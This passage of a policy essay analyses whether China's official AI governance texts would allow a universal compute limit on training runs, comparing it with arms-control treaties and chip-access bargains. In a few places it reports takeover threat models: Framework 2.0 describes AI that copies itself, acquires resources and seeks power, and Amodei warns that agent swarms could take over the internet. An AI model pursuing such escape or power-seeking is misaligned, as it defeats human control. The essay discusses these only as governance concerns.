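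The commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies used distillation. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". The 2023 Initiative refers to "technological monopolies" but leaves open whether the term covers something a government pursues. The ministry's statement suggests that it can, since it applies "monopoly" to a goal of the US government.

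A suspicious official in Beijing would see safety as the latest in a series of changing reasons for restricting the same target. There is a reasonable argument for this suspicion. If a government that only wanted to stay ahead in AI would be just as likely to cite safety as one that sincerely feared losing control of it, then citing safety gives Beijing no evidence of sincerity. Beijing would have no reason to raise its estimate of the odds that the government is sincere, which is already low after four years of chip controls.

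American leaders have made the suspicion easier to hold. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance gave "pro-growth AI policies" precedence over safety concerns. A China Daily editorial said his government was nonetheless turning AI into "a decisive battlefield", and called the chip controls a "blockade" that had continued under both Biden and Trump. In September 2026 President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Statements like Vance's and Trump's will make it hard for Washington to persuade China that it wants chip limits for everyone's sake.

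Xi's July speech contains the most authoritative statement of the pretext argument. In a passage on risk, he called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence, he called for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to "placing one country's security over that of others". The word 安全 means both safety and security, so it was natural for him to address both together.

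On the strict reading, the warning qualifies the call for control: China wants humans to stay in charge of AI but will not accept this as a reason to hold a country back. The tools Xi listed also seem better suited to managing AI than to stopping it, though "laws and regulations" could include a compute limit. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend. However, a state could regard military adoption as inevitable and still want to limit the largest training runs.

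Xi's words do not fully support the strict reading. Saying that someone has *overstretched* national security implies that it has a proper extent. Xi also described the abuse as putting one country's security above that of others. A limit that binds every country, because of a danger to every country, does not obviously do this. China also cannot think that every restriction on technology is an abuse, since it plans some of its own.

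The reply is that Xi did not say who decides when a government has overstretched the concept. In practice Beijing would decide for itself, and in November its foreign and commerce ministries both accused the United States of overstretching it with the rule on remote access to chips. A universal limit could also serve one country's interests. Capping training compute at today's level would preserve the leading country's advantage, so an American proposal to do so would invite the same complaint that Xi made.

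The milder reading fits the speech better, because Xi asked for safety rules and objected to a particular misuse of security. The pretext argument still gives reason to expect that Beijing will examine the motives of whoever proposes a limit. An American government could address that suspicion by offering terms that an insincere government would avoid, such as tight limits on American laboratories. This would not remove every suspicion, but it would be better evidence of sincerity than another speech about safety.

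### Beijing's reply to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that combined a safety argument with a demand for chip controls. He argued that the AI industry should slow down, and predicted that otherwise a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. "Global pacing will require cooperation with China," he wrote. But he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

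Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Two months later, the US Commerce Department introduced its rule on remote access. Whether or not the essay caused the rule, anyone in Beijing who already suspected a pretext could now point to a plan for slowing AI that asked for tighter controls on China.

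At the Foreign Ministry's regular briefing on 14 September, a reporter said that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and others had called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier technology. The reporter added that, according to Amodei, American national security would be at risk if China kept a lead in AI, and asked for comment.

Guo Jiakun, spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, answered that the development of AI concerned the common well-being of all humanity, and that all parties should work together to make it open, inclusive, beneficial to all and a force for good. He added, in the English version quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", which was in no one's interest.

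"Fearmongering" is a loose translation of Guo's phrase 散播各种威胁叙事, which means "spreading threat narratives of all kinds". Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* also uses "threat narratives". The reporter had raised two threats, one from AI that develops too fast and one from China. If Guo meant the first, the ministry was dismissing the main reason for a safety-based compute limit, but if he meant the second, he was only defending his country. The words "of all kinds" suggest he meant both, and Xinhua's headline on the story refers to *AI* threat narratives (人工智能威胁叙事), though that phrase is ambiguous too.

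The rest of Guo's sentence, about confrontation and competition, fits the threat from China better, as does the ministry's earlier position. On 5 June, its spokeswoman Mao Ning answered a question about rivalry between the two countries by saying that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*).

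In an editorial on 13 September, the state-run newspaper Global Times said that Amodei's essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper was objecting to the parts of the essay that singled out China. It was not speaking for the government, but Chinese ministries usually make the same complaint about the chip controls.

Rejecting this proposal leaves Beijing free to accept a limit that it has negotiated itself. The proposal came from private citizens of a rival country, and its terms were worse for China than for the United States. Guo also had reason to say little, because Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September, with AI governance among the expected topics. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that their governments had already agreed in May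 to start a dialogue on AI.

A defender of the strict reading would point out that Guo could easily have welcomed a slower pace and rejected only the chip controls, which would have embarrassed Washington. Instead he began with the benefits of development and did not mention the danger of losing control of AI. This is a fair point, but two sentences from a spokesman are weak evidence, and other officials were discussing the risks at the time. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently published an article calling for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

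Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, pointed to the practical difficulty in the same Los Angeles Times report. If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and continued chip controls, so Guo did not have to say whether Beijing would accept a slower pace if the controls ended.

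## The case that the texts allow limits binding on everyone

In the 2023 Initiative, China objects to exclusive groups, monopolies, unilateral coercion and the obstruction of other countries, but not to limits on AI as such. Each objection concerns who imposes a restriction, how, or why. On the permissive reading, these objections would not apply to a compute limit that every state had adopted and obeyed.

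### Who restricts whom, and why

A compute limit that binds every state would not create an exclusive group, because no state would be outside it. A government that accepts the limit for its own laboratories is not obstructing *other* countries in particular. If the affected states have signed a treaty setting the limit, it is not unilateral either. The charge of monopoly is the hardest to answer, because enforcement would still depend on the few companies that make advanced chips, but those companies would be carrying out a rule that their customers' governments had agreed to.

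The other two texts cause less difficulty. In the 2024 Resolution, the General Assembly was concerned about "actions inconsistent with international law", and a treaty in force is part of that law. The 2025 Action Plan calls for respect for national sovereignty, but states exercise their sovereignty when they agree to limits. The Permanent Court of International Justice took this view in 1923, after Germany had refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal despite promising free passage in the Treaty of Versailles. The victors of the First World War had imposed that treaty on Germany, so the precedent will not reassure a small state that fears it would have no real choice about accepting limits.

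China's conduct fits the argument about who imposes a restriction. On the day it published the Initiative, its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and of unilateral bullying, according to Global Times. That criticism leaves room for controls that are neither abusive nor unilateral, and China has supported some. In December 2017 it voted for Security Council resolution 2397, which it could have vetoed. The resolution capped the world's sales of refined petroleum to North Korea at 500,000 barrels a year, restricting one country's access to an important good. The cap was a penalty for a missile test, though, so the vote is weak evidence of whether China would accept a limit on itself.

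The motives behind a treaty are harder to establish than the list of states that signed it, because motives can't be inspected. The Chinese version of the Initiative uses the word "maliciously", and Xi complained in July 2026 about placing one country's security over that of others. Both suggest that motive matters to Beijing.

The argument also works only if the limit binds everyone. If 150 states signed a treaty and agreed to sell no advanced chips to the rest, they would be a group obstructing other states' AI. They could answer that any state may join by accepting the same rules, which makes them less exclusive than a group that chooses its members by political system. A state that stayed out could still complain of coercion. Security Council authorization would counter the charge that the measure was unilateral, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

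A ceiling on the largest training runs would at least restrict the countries and companies that Chinese scholars complain about. Wang and Jiang, researchers at Fudan University, wrote in July 2026 that a few countries and leading enterprises "continue to concentrate advantages" in computing power, data and models. Few countries have a company that could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the others would lose only the option of such a run in the future.

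### What a limit could build on

The argument so far shows only that China's objections might not apply. Its supporters can also point to several things China favours, each of which would help with one part of a compute limit.

China's proposed risk tiers could determine which training runs the limit covered if they were based on training compute, which a developer can calculate before a run starts. None of the three texts names training compute as a criterion, however. Systems in the top tier would not have to be banned, since a regulator can let a company build a high-risk system under closer supervision. A country can also use tiers unilaterally. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes Washington as tightening access to advanced chips through "a tiered review mechanism".

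The demand for human control is the best reason for a limit. In the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". If nobody can show that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would stay under control, a company that trains it anyway has not ensured that it will. On this view, the developer has to prove that the system is safe, and the limit is the amount of training compute above which nobody has yet done so. The limit would rise as safety research improved. Justifying a permanent ban would require the further assumption that this research will never succeed. A company could reply that an off-switch is enough, and the Initiative does not define control.

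Shared safety testing could support a licence. But in the Action Plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposes only mutual recognition of assessments. That requires national testers who trust each other, not an international examiner with the power to refuse. The proposal appears in a list of help for developing countries, next to training programmes and joint laboratories, so its purpose may be to save them the cost of testing. Testers also usually examine a finished model, by which time the developer has already used the compute. A testing rule would limit compute only if a developer had to pass a test on a smaller or partly trained model before continuing.

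Traceability would matter for enforcement because an inspector checking the size of a training run needs to know which chips were used, for how long and for what. China's call in the Initiative for traceable AI might cover such records, but it leaves open who would do the monitoring. This matters because letting foreign inspectors into data centres would be a much larger concession than keeping logs for a domestic regulator.

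The UN institution that China was willing to discuss in 2023 might administer the limit. But its task in the Initiative is to "coordinate efforts", which is much weaker than setting a threshold or punishing a state that exceeds it. The scientific panel that China supports in the Action Plan could estimate how much compute dangerous abilities require, much as the UN's climate panel estimates warming. States would still have to turn that estimate into a rule in another forum.

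Finally, the Action Plan calls for an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology, which would help to defend a treaty that controlled chip sales. But this wording only allows a state to withhold technology from others, and a compute limit would also require the state to do without it.

### Loss of control and supply chains in Framework 2.0

China's safety documents for domestic use describe the danger in more detail than its diplomatic texts. On 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the Action Plan, the standards body National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (Framework 2.0). According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), China's internet regulator guided the work, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. Framework 2.0 is not binding, but it gives some indication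 of what China means in the Initiative, because TC260 wrote the previous version expressly to implement the Initiative (*AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024).

Framework 2.0 warns about loss of control, saying that a sudden leap in intelligence cannot be ruled out and that AI might then acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes this passage and reports that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thinks the new version must guard against runaway risks to human survival. People who propose compute limits give much the same reason for them.

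The remedies Sheehan and Singer mention are "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and a requirement that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. A circuit breaker stops a system that is already running. If the system had copied itself to computers elsewhere, as the drafters fear, switching off the original would not be enough. The drafters' scenario is therefore a reason to act before training, as a compute limit would. Supporters of compute limits have to draw this conclusion themselves, because none of these remedies depends on the size of a training run.

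Framework 2.0 also adds detail on tiered management. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels, from low to "extremely serious" risk. Regulators are to grade a system by the setting in which people use it, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Compute is not one of these criteria, though it could serve as a rough advance measure of intelligence. The other two depend on what people do with a finished system. A weather model and a general chatbot trained with equal compute would fall in the same tier under a compute threshold, but perhaps not under TC260's scheme. Ten days after the release, TC260 began looking for organisations to draft a formal grading standard, which could still include a compute criterion.

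One passage describes compute itself as a source of risk. According to Jiang, it attributes faster consumption of electricity, land and water to "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure". This qualifies the impression from the Action Plan that China always wants more compute. But the complaint is about poor planning, so an official could agree with it and still want very large training runs in well-placed data centres.

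The committee also regards the loss of chip supplies as a risk. Framework 2.0 includes supply-chain security among its governance measures, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 is more explicit in the 2024 version, warning that "certain countries may use unilateral coercive measures, such as technology barriers and export restrictions", to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. PromptRiskDB's *Risks from AI systems (Risks of supply chain security)* reproduces the clause. The clause's English version keeps the word "maliciously", which the Initiative's English version omits.

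Both sides can use the clause. It confirms that chips belong to the AI supply chain, which readers of the Initiative have to infer, so China's objection does extend to hardware. But the clause refers to unilateral measures by "certain countries", which fits the argument that the objection depends on who imposes a restriction. TC260 also gives "technology barriers" as an example of a unilateral measure. If the phrase means the same thing in the Action Plan, China was asking there for the removal of barriers that one country imposes on others. This is only suggestive, because it compares two English translations and the Chinese terms may differ.

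For an official who works from these documents, losing control of AI and losing access to chips are both safety problems. A universal limit might reduce the danger of losing control. It could make access to chips more or less secure, depending on who ran the supply system.

### Frontier models in the 2026 Chair's Statement

The World AI Conference, which published the Action Plan, addressed safety again a year later in a Chair's Statement. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) dates the statement to 17 July, the opening day. Participants came from more than 100 countries and international organisations. But a chair's statement is normally the host's summary and needs no vote, so this one is better evidence of Chinese policy than of what the participants agreed.

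Point 7 of the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) supports tiered management and repeats the demand that AI always remain under human control. The demand was missing from the Action Plan, so its return somewhat weakens the suspicion that China had dropped it.

Point 8 is about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The chair says advances at the frontier pose potential threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. He asks the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence", to give large language models "necessary guardrails" and to deploy frontier models safely. This places a special duty on companies because of what they can build, regardless of nationality. A compute threshold would work similarly, since only the leading companies would reach it.

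The request for prudence is also the closest any of these documents comes to addressing the pace of research, but it is still a request to *advance* research. The guardrails that developers add to a model do not restrict its size. The chair names no threshold or penalty, and elsewhere recommends building large computing clusters where renewable energy is plentiful.

In point 10, the chair calls for crisis management and emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale". An agreed pause in large training runs could be one of them. But the same sentence is about terrorists, extremists and criminals who misuse AI, and a pause would do little to stop misuse of models that companies had already released. Nothing in the chair's separate demands on access and supply chains suggests that he had a limit on compute in mind.

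### Analysts on the room for agreement

Analysts who see room for agreement with China mostly argue from its interests and say little about the wording of the three texts. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, comes closest to arguing that the texts allow limits binding on everyone. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the 2026 conference, she recalls a public call by more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state for the UN to set binding thresholds for AI development. She thinks China's stronger language on safety "could represent a meaningful opening to revisit this issue". She reasons that, as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has more to gain by showing that it shares foreign concerns. But she adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models, and that nobody knows whether action will follow.

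Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, expects more pre-release testing and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release. That would resemble a testing threshold more than a ceiling. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also a contributor, believes Xi's speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She warns that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A government could pursue any of these aims while training ever larger models.

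Chinese scholars also differ. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, see considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, technical standards and the spread of AI weapons, even as American sanctions become more systematic. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn against modelling AI governance on nuclear control. They argue that the analogy hides differences in how the two technologies work and affect the world, and encourages people to think only about two rival powers. The warning applies to any compute limit that relies on chip inventories and on-site inspections. Su and Jia still favour global cooperation on AI safety.

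Foreign accounts of the official texts are no more definite. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* finds that the Initiative mirrors British and American ideas on testing and risk management, which may leave room for collaboration, but also predicts new conflicts. Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 is mainly for Chinese regulators and companies and does not prepare for any specific international agreement. Sam Daws, who advises an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Global Times in August 2026 that there was still only limited political support for an international agency to evaluate frontier models before deployment. He thought there might be scope for an independent body to monitor risks after deployment, when a compute limit would no longer help.

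These arguments identify at most an opening or a shared interest, and none includes a claim that China has permitted a compute limit. Reading the texts as allowing one goes further than the expert support and has to rely on what China left unsaid.

### Silence and consent

Critics' best argument against this reading is that not prohibiting a limit is different from agreeing to it. If the texts don't mention compute limits, China is free to accept or refuse one, and a negotiator could not cite the Initiative as evidence that China had promised to accept.

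Critics can add that the Action Plan calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and makes no exception for safety. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which binds China as a member of the World Trade Organization, has such an exception. It lets states restrict trade to protect human life or health, provided they do not use the exception to discriminate arbitrarily or to disguise protectionism. The Action Plan could have included a similar clause but does not.

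Point 10 of the Action Plan calls for risk testing and tiered management, and a test is a barrier to any developer who fails it. If countries had to remove every barrier to technology, they would have to abolish the tests that the same document recommends. The more sensible reading is that the drafters did not count ordinary safety rules as "technology barriers". The lack of an exception for safety rules also matters less than it would in a trade agreement. Trade agreements need exceptions because they create duties that other states can enforce, and the Action Plan creates no such duties.

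This reply works well for notification, testing and licensing, which closely resemble what point 10 recommends. It can probably be extended to refusing to license a particular system, since a test has little point if failing it has no consequences. A flat ceiling is harder to defend, because it rules out every model above a certain size before anyone has tested it. Its supporters would have to rely instead on the demand for human control and persuade Beijing that the size of a training run is a good enough guide to the danger.

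## The case that limits would need guaranteed access in return

Under a flat ceiling, China would give up the largest training runs. On the conditional reading, Beijing could accept this if other countries guaranteed its supply of chips for everything below the ceiling. Such a deal would combine China's demands for access to AI and for human control over it. Arms-control treaties offer a model in the principle of peaceful uses, under which a state that gives up a weapon keeps its right to the civilian technology behind it.

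### Peaceful uses in three treaties

The best-known example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Most of its parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination", as long as they keep that promise. All parties also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

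This falls short of a guarantee, because a party that must "facilitate" exchange doesn't have to sell a particular reactor to a particular buyer. The parties also disagree about how far the right extends. Iran has long claimed that the right covers enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for a power station or, if taken further, material for a bomb.

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 repeats the promise of exchange for biological agents and toxins. It also requires parties to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they carry out the convention. But the convention has no inspectors, so a seller can do little to check what a buyer does with a fermenter. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

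Article XI of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is the most demanding of the three treaties' provisions. Parties may not maintain restrictions on chemical trade among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention, and they must review their national trade rules to make them consistent with it. The convention also has its own inspectorate and limits each party to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, which may be held only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This limit is the closest equivalent in the three treaties to a compute ceiling, because it is the same for every party and allows some work below it.

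China belongs to all three treaties and accepts the bargain in nuclear matters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs organised its report for the eleventh NPT review conference under the headings of disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which the five recognised nuclear powers agreed in 2013. In October 2026 Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee that measures against the spread of nuclear weapons must not impair developing countries' right to peaceful nuclear energy. He added that peaceful use must not become a cover for spreading weapons, according to TG&VN's *Trung Quốc kêu gọi cộng đồng quốc tế chung tay giảm thiểu*. The conditional reading applies the same position to compute.

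### The resolutions that China has led since 2021

China has tried to extend the principle from these treaties to technology in general. In 2021 it proposed UN General Assembly resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*. According to People's Daily (2021), it was the first arms-control resolution that China had initiated at the UN in almost thirty years. Resolution 77/96, which has the same title, followed in 2022.

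In both resolutions the Assembly expresses concern that developing countries still face "undue restrictions" when importing goods and technology for peaceful use. It urges states not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", wording close to that of Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. "Undue" implies that some restrictions are justified, and the Assembly makes its request "without prejudice" to states' duties to prevent proliferation.

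Two other passages are more relevant to compute limits. The Assembly says that states can best address proliferation through "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". It then says that control arrangements should ensure that "no restrictions are imposed on access" to peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. Together, the passages amount to a Chinese-led statement that controls are legitimate if everyone negotiates them and they protect access. None of the three AI texts links controls to access so directly. But the resolutions concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so applying them to AI systems that might escape control is an inference.

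The resolutions also differ from the NPT on who holds the right to peaceful uses. Article IV gives it to "all the Parties to the Treaty", so a state outside the treaty cannot claim it. The resolutions recognise an "inalienable right of all States". This difference would suit Pakistan, which has never joined the NPT and is listed as a co-sponsor by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). It is a problem for the conditional reading, because a state that already has a right to the technology need not accept a limit to earn it. The 2021 resolution qualified the right with the words "in accordance with relevant international obligations", but the 2022 version drops them from that sentence.

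China explained the resolution in fairly mild terms. Geng Shuang, who led its delegation in 2021, said that states had founded the export-control regimes with good intentions but often abused them, harming many developing countries. The regimes are groups of supplier states that coordinate their controls. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but does not belong to the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods. In 2022 another Chinese ambassador, Li Song, said that supporting the resolution did not mean choosing sides, according to Xinhua. He presented it as the start of an open dialogue on export controls within the UN.

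Many governments disagreed. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the 2021 draft by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that the United States voted against it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Fewer than half of the participating states voted for it, but it passed because abstentions do not count in the result.

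States in the export-control groups generally argue that controls make peaceful trade possible, because a supplier can sell sensitive goods with more confidence if it can check the buyer. They can also point to Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to control exports that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The 2021 resolution gave them a more specific reason for concern, because it asked the Secretary-General to gather views on which export restrictions were undue. That would give importing countries a say in judging their suppliers' controls. The United Nations published the replies in a report, including those from the United States, Britain and the European Union. The 2022 resolution only encourages states to identify "gaps and challenges", perhaps as a concession.

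The Assembly adopted a fourth resolution in the series on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it had again passed by a large vote but gave no figures. Support may well have grown since 2021, but the 2024 Resolution on AI, which does not mention undue restrictions, passed without a vote.

Russia's attempt to include access to technology in a UN text on AI met similar resistance. In November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology outlet. A Russian diplomat said that Western states had objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology. The draft offered them no limit on dangerous AI in exchange. The conditional reading assumes that some of these governments would share more in return for such a limit, but neither vote tested this.

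### What each side would give

Suppose the ceiling were 10^25 FLOP. China would promise to stay below it, declare its large data centres and admit inspectors. The United States, the Netherlands and the other governments that control the chip supply chain would promise to let their companies sell to China on the same terms as to any other party. Those governments could stop sales only after an international agency had found a violation. This last term would be the biggest change, because American officials can now refuse an export licence on grounds that Washington alone defines.

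The 2024 Resolution contains some language that could support guaranteed access. The "non-discriminatory business environment" in paragraph 6 could become a rule against refusing a party because of its nationality, and paragraph 4 supports wider access to infrastructure. In paragraph 2, the UN General Assembly encourages more financing and technical assistance, which poorer countries would need before they could use a right to buy chips. Paragraph 5 is less helpful because the Assembly encourages technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms". The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, goes further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It wants AI technology transfer to be "mandated" and lists access to compute among the gaps to close.

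The relevant clauses of the 2025 Action Plan are point 4, which calls for faster construction of computing infrastructure, and point 12, which covers help for developing countries. The treaty could also build on point 5, which covers the open flow of "non-sensitive" resources, by treating chips as sensitive only when someone used them above the ceiling. None of these clauses makes access depend on accepting a limit, so negotiators would have to create that link.

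An agency would need to know where the chips were and how they were being used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a method in which software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The owner would keep records of each training run, and an inspector could later check that the snapshots matched the records. A large undeclared run would leave snapshots that matched no record. Inspectors would also have to track new chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

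China would want a say in how such software worked. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. A mechanism that lets an inspector see what a chip is doing could also let a foreign government spy on that activity or switch the chip off. If Chinese engineers could examine the software and Chinese inspectors could visit American data centres, the risk would at least be mutual.

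Several published proposals offer countries access to chips in return for safety commitments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries that enforce agreed safety standards. Certified countries could then jointly refuse to export specialised hardware to uncertified countries. Certification would depend on a country's rules, not its alliances, so China could qualify.

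O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that member states regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them, partly through export controls on chips. The title refers to "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the founding of the IAEA. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to lead, so until China joined, the arrangement would look to Beijing like the "exclusive groups" it condemned in the 2023 Initiative.

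The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) would have the United States and China lead the coalition together. It aims to preserve access to many current uses of AI, but this is a weaker commitment than a promise to sell new chips, and China's complaint is mainly about chips.

### Where the comparison with arms control fails

The comparison assumes that inspectors can tell peaceful work from forbidden work. Enriched uranium has only a few uses, and inspectors can measure its enrichment level, but the same chip can forecast the weather, run a chatbot or help to plan a military operation. A treaty that allowed everything below the ceiling would also allow military AI below it, which the American controls exist largely to prevent China from developing. The treaty could exclude military customers, but checking who really uses a Chinese data centre would be no easier than it is now. To accept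 such a treaty, Washington would have to decide that uncontrollable AI was a greater danger than better-equipped Chinese forces.

A buyer could also pool chips acquired for permitted work. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, and if all the chips could work together on one run, they would reach the proposed ceilings in roughly these times:

| Ceiling (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
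|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A country that wants to offer chatbots to a large population might need 100,000 chips or more, and it could use them to exceed either of the two lower ceilings within a week. The IAEA aims to detect within about a month any diversion of material that could go straight into a bomb. Monthly inspections would be too infrequent to enforce a low ceiling, so the chips would need continuous monitoring.

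China has raised this worry about nuclear material. In the same October speech, Li warned of a country without nuclear weapons that was stockpiling plutonium and revising its "three non-nuclear principles", a description that fits only Japan. The IAEA inspects Japan's plutonium, but the size of the stock still alarmed Li. Chinese officials would probably view a rival's stock of inspected chips the same way.

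One remedy is to make pooling harder. The RAND paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) discusses chips that can connect at high speed only to a fixed set of others. A buyer could still run finished models on many small groups of chips, but training one very large model across the groups would be slow. That might give inspectors enough time to react, though the protection would weaken if developers got better at training over slow connections. A higher ceiling would also help, but it would permit more powerful models.

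The NPT is also a poor model because it made inequality permanent. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had carried out its first test in October 1964. A treaty that let companies already above the ceiling continue would repeat this arrangement, and the United States would probably benefit most. Negotiators could instead follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no privileged class and requires parties with stockpiles to destroy them. Even then, a freeze might affect countries unequally.

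The United States' biggest concession would be its lead in chip supply. It would give up a means of pressure that it has built since 2022, and it could not recall the chips if China later left the treaty. A defender of the bargain can reply that the lead will shrink anyway as Chinese chipmakers improve, so Washington should trade it for limits while it still has value. Suppliers could also deliver in stages, sending each shipment only after China passed an inspection. Chips age quickly, so a country that broke the rules and lost its supply would fall behind within a few years.

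Beijing has the opposite worry, that the supplier will withdraw first. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and stockpile, and to accept closer inspection, in return for sanctions relief. China helped negotiate the deal. In 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a promise to supply chips would last any longer.

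The IAEA's nuclear fuel reserve is a partial model for guaranteeing access. Since 2019 the agency has kept low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that comply with inspections but lose their supply for political reasons. An agency could keep a similar reserve of chips, though it would have to replace them every few years. Selling China the machines to make its own advanced chips would be a stronger guarantee. The sale would give Beijing confidence because it would be hard for Washington to reverse, but Washington would resist it for the same reason.

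China may also want foreign chips less than the conditional reading assumes. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying the H200 even when Washington allowed it. This could reflect a policy of self-sufficiency that no guarantee would change, or a reasonable reluctance to depend on licences that Washington could cancel. China's response to a firm offer of long-term supply, or of chipmaking machines, would help show which explanation is right.

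### Whether China has offered such a deal

No Chinese official is widely known to have publicly proposed accepting a compute limit in return for chips. Officials have separately made statements that come close to each half of such a deal. At the Security Council in September 2026, China called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation for the sake of safety, according to CNews. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, also accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. CNews does not say which restrictions China had in mind, and its summary is too brief to show whether Fu linked them to access.

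China's foreign ministry made a clearer statement about access in response to the December resolution on peaceful uses. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, began by citing the rapid development of AI and the widening technological gap between rich and poor countries. He said the resolution contained specific requests for lifting undue restrictions, and that abusing export controls to build a "technological iron curtain" had no popular support. Guo thus applied the principle of peaceful uses to AI, but he did not mention any limit that China would accept in exchange for access.

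A month earlier, on 2 November, his colleague Mao Ning of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said that the draft called for balancing development and security, and for states to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their international obligations. In an AI treaty, those obligations would include the compute limit, so her wording would fit a bargain that exchanged limits for access. But Mao also spoke of developing countries' "lawful rights" to peaceful technology. Officials who regard access as a right will probably ask for it before discussing limits, whereas Washington would want the limits in place before it sold the chips.

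## When a compute limit would be non-discriminatory

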